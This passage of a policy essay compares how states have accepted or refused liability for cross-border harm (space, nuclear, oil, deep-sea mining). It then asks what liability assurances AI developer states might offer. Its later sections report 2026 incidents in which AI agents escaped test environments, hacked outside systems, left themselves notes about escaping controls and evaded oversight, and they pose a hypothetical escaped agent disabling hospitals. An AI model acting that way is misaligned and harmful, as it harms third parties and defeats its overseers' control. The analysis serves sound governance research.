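A duty of due diligence does not help victims of an accident that happens despite careful regulation. The Assembly's question had referred to states that "caused significant harm", without mentioning a breach, so the court could have discussed liability for lawful conduct, but it answered under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. A month later, the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) took a similar approach, requiring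 states to supervise private operators with due diligence and letting any state invoke a breach. None of its seven articles would require a state to pay for harm that occurred despite its due diligence.

The United States went beyond refusing to pay for blameless harm and denied that states have any legal duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate as a whole. Governments accepted a duty of care fairly easily in 2001, when breaching it seemed unlikely to cost much. Some are less comfortable with it now that the court has linked it to full reparation for climate damage.

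## Why governments refused liability, and when they accepted it

Since 2006 the General Assembly has returned every few years to the ILC's articles on prevention and principles on allocation of loss, without deciding whether to turn them into a treaty. The views governments gave in the Sixth Committee, most recently in 2019 and 2022, don't fully explain why they agreed to pay for some accidents and not others.

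### The debates of 2019 and 2022

The United States wants both texts to stay non-binding. In 2019 its delegate, David Bigge, called them "innovative and aspirational", according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2020). He thought more governments would accept them if they stayed non-binding. Bigge (2022), in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, repeated that the ILC had not designed them as the basis of a global treaty.

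The United Kingdom said in 2019 that a convention was "neither necessary nor desirable" because binding treaties already covered particular industries and regions. This argument works well for oil tankers, which have a treaty and a compensation fund, but poorly for offshore oil platforms. Indonesia asked for such a treaty for platforms after the Montara spill and did not get one.

Iran preferred to wait. It said in 2019 that the time did not seem "ripe" because countries first needed to develop their own liability rules, and in 2022 it asked for further study. It also claimed that if every state showed due diligence, no victim would be left without a remedy. That is wrong for the accidents the ILC found hardest, as in the solvent tank example, where the upstream government had been careful and the town still lost $30 million. China wanted no convention until "the requisite conditions were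 in place", but did not list them.

Portugal hoped for a single convention that would give prevention and compensation equal legal force. El Salvador wanted a binding treaty under which states would answer for significant harm abroad from activities on their territory. It suggested that a working group draft a model law if governments could not agree on a treaty. The Netherlands wanted the prevention articles themselves to require states to ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation.

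Egypt made the most radical proposal of 2022. Article 3 of the prevention articles requires a state to take appropriate measures against harm. According to the United Nations, Egypt wanted the duty to focus on results, "namely the avoidance of harm". Under that wording, the upstream government would have broken its duty when the tank split, however good its inspections were, and would have owed the full $50 million under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. Egypt and Sudan also asked for a clearer definition of "physical consequences", the phrase that limits which harms the articles cover.

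Seventeen delegations spoke in 2022. At least five of them (Mexico, Egypt, El Salvador, Portugal and Sierra Leone) supported a convention or wanted governments to consider one. Three opposed a convention: the United States, Türkiye, and New Zealand, which also spoke for Australia and Canada. The balance had been different in 2006, when Matheson found that a substantial majority of the governments that had commented favoured non-binding recommendations. But most UN members said nothing in 2022, and a treaty without the United States, Canada and Australia would leave out much hazardous industry. Some speakers who wanted stronger rules still wanted companies to pay. Mexico preferred strict liability for the operator, and Chile spoke of attributing liability to operators.

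The small island states put the case for victims most directly. Challenger (2022), in *AOSIS Sixth Committee Statement on Transboundary Harm*, spoke for 39 of them and called it "inequitable, and frankly unjust" to expect them to use their small budgets to repair harm caused by others. These states account for less than 1 percent of the world's fossil fuel production. She also said that customary law already includes a duty to compensate. Iran, speaking the same afternoon, said that neither treaties nor custom contained specific rules on liability. The payments governments have made support Iran's view.

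The island states asked for more discussions but did not demand a convention, though Micronesia was open to one. Micronesia and other Pacific states were already seeking an opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, and this may have looked like a faster way to get an answer.

 

In 2022 Sierra Leone's delegate, Mr. Turay, argued that delay leads to more delay, as governments let a text mature, leave the courts to develop it, and then find further reasons to put off a decision. He said this could only strengthen the committee's reputation as a "graveyard" for the ILC's work, and he asked for meaningful debates and a review of how often the committee held them. The UN General Assembly had taken up the item every three years since 2007. Its resolution that December, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), set the next discussion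 for the 82nd session, in 2027, five years later.

### Cost and control

Governments accepted liability in the space treaty without knowing how much they might have to pay. The treaty sets no ceiling on the launching state's liability, and most governments opposed adding one. Uncertainty about the amount is still an obvious reason to refuse liability, and it fits the nuclear treaties, in which governments promised public money only up to a fixed amount.

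Investment treaties also do not fit the pattern neatly. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) contrasts governments' reluctance to pay for cross-border pollution with the more than 3,000 treaties that protect foreign investors, under which tribunals have awarded "crippling" sums. The comparison is imperfect because under these treaties a government pays for its own treatment of an investor, not for a private accident. Still, governments accepted a cost they could not predict, presumably because they wanted the investment.

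Governments also say they refuse liability because they can't control everything a private company does. The rule for deep-sea mining is consistent with this, since a sponsoring state owes nothing if it supervised the company properly. But lack of control doesn't explain why a launching state pays for damage from private rocket launches as well as its own, or why a flag state pays nothing when one of its tankers spills oil, even though it can inspect its ships.

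Doeker and Gehring observed in *Private or International Liability for Transnational Environmental Damage* (1990) that states with strong private industries refused liability even for private activities under their control. States that owned the industry could more easily promise to pay. The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability let socialist countries, whose governments ran the reactors themselves, offer a state guarantee in place of the operator's insurance.

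### Protecting industry

When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in the English Channel in 1967, traditional maritime law limited the owner's liability to $48. Britain, facing a large clean-up bill, asked for new rules. Shipping countries tried to keep the extra burden on their industry small, as one would expect if governments resist liability to protect their companies.

But Liberia, where many foreign owners registered their ships, wanted to protect those owners. It suggested that governments jointly pay for relief instead of imposing heavier liability on a "hard-pressed" industry. The other governments declined, and the oil companies ended up financing the fund. Concern for an industry can therefore be a reason for state liability as well as against it.

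For nuclear power, Western Europe depended on American suppliers, who already had protection from liability at home. The Paris Convention directed claims to the operator but limited its liability to $15 million, which national law could reduce to $5 million. The suppliers feared that victims of a large accident would sue them for the rest. According to Doeker and Gehring, their pressure led governments to add public money for compensation in 1963. Nobody had represented possible victims at the expert meetings that drafted the convention.

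Governments' desire to protect industry better explains why they neglected treaties that make companies pay, such as the Basel protocol on hazardous waste. In *Beyond the Liability Wall*, Sachs (2008) counted more than a dozen civil liability treaties, few of which had entered into force. He blamed conflicts between developed and developing countries, negotiations that required a lot of resources for little expected benefit, and terms that governments found too onerous.

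### Polluters and moral hazard

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The oil funds follow this principle fairly well, since shipowners and oil importers pay. Nuclear liability rules do not, because taxpayers cover part of the damage and a supplier of defective steel may pay nothing.

The polluter-pays principle is also a weaker objection to state liability than it seems. A launching state can pay the foreign victims and then recover money from the launch company, so the polluter still bears some or all of the cost. If the company is bankrupt, requiring the polluter to pay does not compensate the victims.

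A better objection is moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else will pay for the consequences. A company that expects its government to cover any shortfall has less reason to insure itself or spend money on safety. The dark fleet's uninsured tankers are consistent with this, because oil importers pay the share the shipowners should have covered.

Space launches show how a government can limit moral hazard. The United States requires a licence and insurance before a private launch, and it has a reason to check both because it is itself liable. None of the delegations raised moral hazard in the 2019 or 2022 debate, so it probably wasn't one of their main concerns.

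Quentin-Baxter also warned that compensation should not become "a tariff for causing avoidable harm", according to *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law*. A rich state might choose to pay its neighbours rather than regulate its factories. This risk is a good reason to keep the duty of care alongside a duty to pay, but it doesn't justify leaving victims without compensation.

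### Who expects to be the victim

Governments may also refuse liability because they expect to pay more often than they collect, as with climate change. When small island states proposed an insurance pool in 1991, others saw them as having little "to offer the developed world in exchange for financial transfers". The unclear law also helped the large emitters in the negotiations, because they could present any money they gave as aid if no rule obliged them to pay.

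Some governments have changed their positions. At the Stockholm conference in 1972, Australia, Canada, China and Egypt were among those that wanted strict liability for cross-border harm. The next year Australia took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from nuclear tests in the Pacific. By 2022 Australia and Canada saw little to gain from a convention, and China had said in 2019 that it wanted to wait. Of the four, only Egypt still wanted stricter rules. Australia had meanwhile become the state of origin in the Montara spill, though over fifty years there may be other reasons for these changes.

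The same interest appeared on a smaller scale in a dispute during the 2019 debate. Bosnia and Herzegovina cited the prevention articles in objecting to Croatia's plan to store radioactive waste two miles from the Bosnian town of Novi Grad. Croatia replied that it was entitled to build the store on its own territory, and pointed out that Bosnia and Herzegovina had never commented on the agenda item before.

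Liability for space activities doesn't fit this explanation well. Most countries had no rockets and could only be victims, yet the United States and the Soviet Union accepted unlimited liability towards all of them. Doeker and Gehring attribute this to both superpowers' security interest in keeping the arms race out of space. Liability was part of a larger agreement on how states should behave there.

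The states that nuclear-powered ships could harm had bargaining power, because merchant ships need foreign ports and a port state can refuse them entry. In Vienna, governments settled for a minimum liability limit of $5 million for nuclear plants on land. Largely the same governments, sometimes represented by the same delegates, agreed on a much higher limit for nuclear ships, backed by a state guarantee.

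The convention on nuclear ships never entered into force because it covered warships, which neither superpower would accept. But its terms made it easier to negotiate agreements with individual countries for the nuclear ships *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn*. Even the port states did not get enough money to cover the estimated damage from an accident, but they did much better than the island states in 1991. This suggests that being a likely victim matters less than having something the other side needs.

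### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases. Source states are those where the activity takes place or that license, register or sponsor it, and their number is approximate.

| Case | Who pays | Cap | State's duty | Source states | Has anyone used the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space launches | Launching state | None | Full compensation for damage on the ground, without fault | Two main ones in 1972 | One claim by 2008, settled for about half |
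| Nuclear power in western Europe | Operator, then governments | €1.5 billion | Cover the operator's shortfall and provide public funds | About ten | No known case |
| Oil tankers | Shipowner, then oil importers | 203 million SDRs, or 750 million with the Supplementary Fund | None for spills by its own ships | Dozens | No state duty, but the funds pay regularly |
| Deep-sea mining | Company | None agreed | Due diligence | A few sponsors | No known case |
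| Montara oil spill | Company | No treaty cap | Due diligence | One | No, Indonesia claimed only from the company |
| Climate change | Voluntary contributors | None | Due diligence, with reparation for a breach | Nearly all | No known reparation |

A small number of source states does not by itself predict that they will accept liability. Only a few states sponsor deep-sea mining, and they still refused to cover what the companies can't pay. A cap on liability does not predict acceptance either, since the one treaty that makes the state pay first has no cap.

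### When states agreed to pay

During the oil pollution talks in 1969, an American delegate proposed that governments contribute only if the cost of insurance would make it "uneconomic for vessel owners to continue in business". Shipowners could afford the insurance, so governments did not contribute. Doeker and Gehring thought the same test explained why governments did contribute for nuclear power, where the industry could not carry the risk alone. They concluded that states accept full liability only where security matters more than economics, and otherwise add public money only when an industry needs it.

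Later events partly support them. When India opened its nuclear industry to private companies in 2025, it retained its commitment to pay for damage above the operator's limit. In offshore oil, where companies could pay, governments did not accept liability. North Sea oil companies set up a voluntary compensation scheme in the 1970s, and a 1976 convention on the same subject had almost no effect, partly because victims would have gained little from it.

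Deep-sea mining is the main difficulty for their rule. A mining company with no revenue may be unable to pay for a ruined fishery. Under the 1969 test, that is a reason for governments to contribute, but they have not agreed to. One difference is that nobody with the power to stop the industry has made state liability a condition of letting it proceed. Nuclear suppliers could withhold equipment and port states could close their harbours, but a coastal state that fears for its fishery cannot stop mining in either way.

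States have accepted a duty to pay mainly when they needed others' cooperation to get something they wanted, and they accepted it for particular activities. It is usually clear which country launched a rocket or licensed a reactor, so a government knows roughly what it is answering for. Canada's promise to cover damage from drilling in the Beaufort Sea was narrower still, applying to one project and one neighbour.

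Governments also had to think they could bear the cost. For nuclear power, they capped it. For space, they set no cap, but accidents had been trivial and a launching state could reject a claims commission's award. Each superpower was exposed to the other's accidents, which probably helped them agree. But mutual exposure can't be essential, because most port states had no nuclear ships of their own.

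The evidence for these conditions comes from very few cases. Doeker and Gehring warned against generalising from a small number of conventions that fall into only three groups. Many of the same governments negotiated the nuclear treaties within a few years, so those treaties are not independent cases. With so few examples, it is easy to find conditions afterwards that fit them all. India's law is a newer example, but it is a national law that a later parliament can change.

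Governments with very different interests have declined a general duty to pay since 1978, in the ILC, in the Sixth Committee and in negotiations over particular industries. There is much less evidence on whether a state that accepts such a duty will honour it after a disaster. The Soviet Union and Japan had not joined the nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents happened. After its satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada, the Soviet Union paid only part of Canada's claim and admitted no liability.

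## What the record predicts for AI developer states

Suppose the countries where companies build frontier AI, the developer states, ask other countries not to develop it. A country that agrees, a forgoing state, gives up a possible industry but remains exposed to accidents with systems built elsewhere. A developer state might therefore offer a liability-based assurance, a promise that victims will get compensation if its AI harms the forgoing state.

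### Why a forgoing state might want an assurance

Without a promise of payment regardless of fault, a state that had given up building such AI systems would have to prove, from files held abroad, that the developer state had regulated carelessly. It might have few engineers able to interpret those files.

The promise might also make accidents less likely. A government that has to pay for them has a reason to inspect laboratories and require insurance, as the American government does with private rocket launches.

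Even a refusal would give the forgoing state some evidence of how risky the other government thinks its companies' systems are. A government that really believes they are safe should expect the promise to cost it little. It might still refuse because it fears setting a precedent, so a refusal wouldn't prove that it expects an accident.

Published plans for AI treaties discuss other inducements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and would use sanctions if that failed. This bargain differs from a liability-based assurance because the developer states would stop too. *International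 Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and discusses how governments could build scientific consensus, set standards, audit developers, verify compliance and give states incentives to take part. A liability-based assurance would be another such incentive.

### An AI agent in a foreign hospital network

In a hypothetical accident, an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that can operate computers and carry out long tasks by itself. The agent gets out of its test environment, reaches the internet and disables a network shared by forty hospitals in a forgoing state. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances drive further, and thirty patients die. The damage comes to $3 billion. American officials had reviewed the containment plan and made the company fix every weakness they found.

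The ILC's 2001 and 2006 texts apply only to harm caused through the "physical consequences" of an activity. Only data crossed the border, and a server running a model isn't dangerous in the way a tank of solvent is. A lawyer for the developer state would therefore argue that the texts don't apply.

Thirty people are dead because machines stopped working. That is a physical result in the ordinary sense, and it has little in common with the economic policy losses that the ILC meant to exclude. The wider reading therefore seems better for deaths and damaged equipment, but much less convincing for stolen patient records or lost revenue.

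In the ILC's example of a weapons depot, the texts cover an accidental explosion but not the firing of the weapons in a war. An agent that escapes from a test resembles the accidental explosion. If a user had told the agent to attack the hospitals, the case would be more like firing the weapons, so the texts probably fit escapes better than deliberate misuse.

Governments have not clarified the phrase, so a forgoing state would be unwise to rely on it. It could ask for an assurance that expressly covers harm done through software. Even then, Tran (2026) warns in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a comparison of compensation schemes, that governments may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity deserves.

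The rest of the scope test is easier to meet. Thirty deaths are plainly significant harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. After that, a government could hardly claim that such an escape was unforeseeable.

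#### The state of origin

If the company, its staff and its servers are all in the United States, the United States is the state of origin. But if the engineers are in California and the servers are in Norway, the texts don't settle which country is the state of origin. The ILC's commentary treats territory as the dominant test, so Norway might have to answer for an American company's model because it allowed the data centre. One could also argue that the activity is the testing, which the engineers direct from California.

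The space treaties avoid this problem by letting the victim claim full compensation from any launching state. An AI assurance could be even simpler, with the developer state promising to accept liability for harm caused by companies based on its territory, wherever their servers are.

#### Developer, deployer or user

The operator, meaning whoever is in command or control of the AI agent, could be the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product, or the user who gave it a task.

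| How the accident begins | Likely operator | Likely state of origin |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escapes from the developer's own test | Developer | Where the developer runs the test |
| A customer's agent, running on the developer's servers, exceeds its task | Deployer or developer | Disputed between the deployer's state and the state with the servers |
| Someone downloads a model, modifies it and runs it alone | Whoever runs it | Where that person runs it |

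A small incident in Australia shows the difficulty with the second case. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user, the developer and the deployer each had some control over what happened. The user gave the order, though he presumably didn't know the agent would carry it out that way. The developer could have trained the agent differently, and the deployer could have restricted what it could do.

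In the third case, the developer resembles a firm that sold a plant years ago and normally no longer counts as its operator. The victims might then have a claim only against a small company or an individual with no money.

Channelling liability to one party, as the nuclear treaties do, would settle the question in advance. Tran doubts that this can work for AI. Nuclear liability falls on large companies that own reactors, whereas many AI deployers are small firms in poorer countries and couldn't bear the loss. It is also hard to trace each firm's contribution. These are good reasons not to channel claims to deployers, but they apply less to frontier developers, which are few, large and easy to identify.

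The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, takes this approach. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt independent deployers, cloud hosts and users from liability under the act. A developer that released a model for download would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. The ILC's principles allow governments to place liability on one party in this way, as governments had already done with shipowners.

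Yet the bill might not help the forty hospitals. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Disrupting critical infrastructure also counts, but only if the infrastructure is American. Thirty deaths are too few to qualify, and much of the $3 billion would be cancelled treatment and emergency costs, which a court might not treat as property damage. The model must also have some link to the state that passed the law, such as being available to buy or use there.

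### Five possible offers

A developer state could offer the forgoing state anything from earlier warnings to full compensation. The table lists these offers from most to least likely, based on the record since 1978. The payments are based on hypothetical terms. The company carries $500 million of insurance and is liable for no more than that amount, a fund adds $1 billion, and a state guarantee brings the total to $2 billion.

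| Rank | Offer | Closest precedent | Payment after the $3 billion hospital accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevention and notification | 2001 articles | Nothing |
| 2 | Operator liability with insurance | 2006 principles | $500 million |
| 3 | Pooled fund | Oil spill funds | $1.5 billion |
| 4 | Capped state guarantee | Nuclear treaties | $2 billion |
| 5 | Uncapped state liability | Space treaty | $3 billion |

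On these terms, the offers become less likely as they become more generous.

Governments have accepted duties of prevention most readily because they can control whether they comply. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. Lawyers dispute the scope of that principle, but a developer state could promise to supervise its laboratories and report escapes without accepting the paper's argument.

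The record on operator liability is more mixed, since so few governments ratified the Basel, Lugano and Kiev agreements. A national law is more likely than a treaty. For now, a foreign hospital suing in the United States would probably have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if American courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers, which would make them liable even if they took care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) likewise found courts reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability.

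AI risk is also hard to insure, because insurers have no long record of AI accidents to price from and a single disaster could cost more than any of them can pay. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors put up money in advance and collect a high return, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens.

The article also estimates how much cover this could provide. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, and would charge that 2 percent plus four to six times that amount for taking an unfamiliar risk. Developers would then pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year. If five companies paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The table uses the higher figure. Regulation and growing confidence might later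 raise the cover to $3 billion to $5 billion, roughly the cost of the hospital accident or a little more.

A pooled fund would be fairly easy to administer, because computing power is much easier to measure than chemical cargoes. Governments could charge each company according to the computing power it uses to train models, as the oil funds charge importers by the tonne. But the companies might object more than oil importers do, because with only five contributors, each would pay a large share of the bill for a rival's accident.

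The Covid-19 pandemic provides another precedent for a fund. Covax, a vaccine distribution programme, worked with the World Health Organization and UNICEF to set up no-fault compensation for people injured by the vaccines, including people in countries with weak courts. As Tran points out, governments had an urgent public reason to distribute the vaccines. Using public money to insure a commercial AI company is harder to justify, because the public would bear the losses while shareholders kept the profits.

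Governments have nevertheless given capped guarantees when an industry would not go ahead without them. American companies hesitated to invest in reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators bought $50 million to $65 million of private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed a further amount above that. Frontier AI companies have gone ahead without such a guarantee, which is the main reason this offer ranks below the fund.

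The order of the fund and the guarantee could easily be reversed, since a fund needs contributors, rules and staff, while a guarantee needs only a government willing to sign. Canada's promise to cover oil damage from the Beaufort Sea is probably the closest precedent for a liability-based assurance.

Uncapped liability comes last because governments have accepted it only for space.

### What a capped guarantee would be worth

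A forgoing state can estimate the value of a guarantee by multiplying the chance of an accident by the payment due and by the chance that the developer state pays. The figures below are invented, cover ten years and assume the $2 billion cap.

| Accident | Loss | Chance of accident | Chance of payment | Expected loss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network fails | $3 billion | 5% | 80% | $150 million | $80 million |
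| National power grid fails | $50 billion | 1% | 50% | $500 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | $2 trillion | 0.1% | 5% | $2 billion | $0.1 million |
| Total | | | | $2.65 billion | $90.1 million |

The guarantee is worth about $90 million, or 3.4 percent of the expected loss. Nearly all of that value comes from the smallest accident. If the developer state removed the cap and the chances of payment stayed the same, the value would rise to $470 million. But a government that would pay $2 billion might well refuse to pay $50 billion. If the chance of full payment after the grid failure fell from 50 to 2 percent, removing the cap would not increase the guarantee's value for that accident.

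Better precautions could be worth more than the guarantee. If inspections cut all three risks by a tenth, the forgoing state would save $265 million in expected losses, almost three times the guarantee's value. Most of that saving comes from the catastrophe row. Without it, the same inspections would save only $65 million, less than the guarantee is worth. A country should therefore press for inspections if it takes the catastrophe seriously, and for money if it mainly fears accidents like the hospital failure.

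The state also has to weigh the $90 million against what it gives up. Many countries are unlikely to build frontier AI anyway, so they give up little by promising not to, and developer states gain little from the promise. Developer states would gain most from promises by countries that could build it, but $90 million is unlikely to persuade those countries.

### What legislators did in 2025 and 2026

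Recent AI laws and proposals put liability on companies, and even that has been difficult. The European Union proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to sue, but later withdrew it. It kept a separate directive on product liability, which from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios. Neither directive was meant to make governments pay for companies' accidents.

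AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* reported in June 2025 that US state legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills. A Rhode Island bill would have let people injured by a model they had never used sue its developer, even if the developer had taken considerable care, provided that the model's actions would have been negligent or intentional in a human. The version of New York's RAISE Act then pending relied on civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's SB 813, by contrast, offered developers protection from claims if they met external safety standards.

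California did pass a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The law would help the foreign hospitals only against the company, and only if they could sue in California.

International promises have stayed close to the first of the five offers, prevention and notification, which is the least demanding. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, the two most important developer states, did not sign, so even this offer is far from certain.

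### The AI incidents of 2026

The real case closest to the hospital example happened in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reported that the company took months to disclose the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable, and a task force began investigating, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026).

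After the Montara spill, Australia treated compensation as a matter between Indonesia and the oil company. This time Australia was the affected state, and its prime minister directed his criticism at the company involved. He complained about the late warning, which a duty of notification would address directly.

Other authorities also acted against the companies. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that fifteen American state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, including notes that the agent had left itself about escaping its controls. A forgoing state has no such power over an American company, so it has good reason to ask for a duty to preserve records along with the duty to notify.

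In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct and asking the court to prohibit further unauthorised access. California's attorney general filed a separate suit on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He wants the court to order the return of money that people and organisations lost and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

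The European Commission has been preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open as early as December 2026 and that fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales. Such fines punish the company without compensating anyone harmed.

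The Commission may not have the power to impose one, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, a Commission official argued that the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test model as one a company had put into service.

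If the official is right, the EU can act against a foreign AI company without asking the company's home state for anything, because AI companies want to sell to Europeans. A small forgoing state has much less leverage over them, so it needs an assurance more than the EU does.

These responses support only limited conclusions. Most came from American or European authorities enforcing their own laws, which are naturally aimed at companies. The incidents also did little damage compared with the hospital example, and large developers could presumably pay for it. Governments have not yet faced an AI accident that leaves foreign victims with large uncompensated losses, so the incidents support the first two ranks in the table but provide little evidence about the last two.

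### Reasons the prediction could be wrong

Most of the record comes from debates about a general duty that every state would have owed to every other. A liability-based assurance would instead be part of a bargain, and governments have been more willing to accept liability when they wanted something in return, as when the owners of nuclear ships needed access to foreign ports.

Some states that hold back could have a similar advantage. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In a bargain where the two continue and others hold back, the countries next in line could ask a high price for doing so. But Scher and colleagues' proposal also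 includes economic sanctions, and a powerful state may prefer threatening other countries to promising them money. Countries far behind the frontier would have little bargaining power in either case.

The small number of developer states also makes AI look more like space. Two states could settle the terms between themselves, and each would be exposed to the other's accidents. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted unlimited liability for space accidents when past accidents had been trivial. AI developers and governments already talk about catastrophes, so they would know that unlimited liability could be ruinous. Tran adds that rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement on liability harder, because each has a strategic reason to protect its lead and leave others with the risk.

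A government's involvement in frontier AI could matter more than the bargain or the number of states. Funding an AI company would not make the company's conduct attributable to the state, but running the laboratory or directing the particular test from which an agent escapes could. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals to move the most powerful models into a joint international laboratory. The governments that set up such a laboratory would look much like operators and could hardly tell victims to sue a private company.

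Tran finds that few scholars want states to guarantee full compensation for harm from AI, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. If frontier AI becomes a government project, a state guarantee would be considerably more likely than the table suggests.

These points justify moving the capped guarantee up to third place for the few countries that could soon build frontier AI. They make a weaker case for uncapped liability, because a developer state can give those countries a valuable promise and still limit what it might have to pay.

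### When money is no use

An offer to pay compensation after an accident is useful only if somebody is left to pay it and somebody is left to receive it. Compensation would be almost meaningless if an AI system killed most of the people in a forgoing state, and nobody could claim it if the system killed everyone.

A smaller disaster could still ruin the company or state that owes damages. van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. A developer state could raise taxes to pay, but the same accident might have wrecked its economy. Shares in AI companies would probably fall sharply just when victims needed the companies to pay. This is why the invented chance of payment after a catastrophe was only 5 percent.

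Paying in advance would help with some of this. A developer state could put the $2 billion in an account in a third country, as catastrophe bonds set money aside before a disaster. The agreement could release part of it once an independent body confirmed a specified event, such as an escaped agent disabling a hospital network, rather than after years in court. The money would remain available after a change of government or a budget crisis in the developer state, though it would cover only a thousandth of a $2 trillion loss.

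A forgoing state that mainly fears catastrophe should therefore use its bargaining power to secure the right to inspect laboratories and to have a dangerous test stopped. These rights go beyond the temporary suspension it could request under the 2001 articles.
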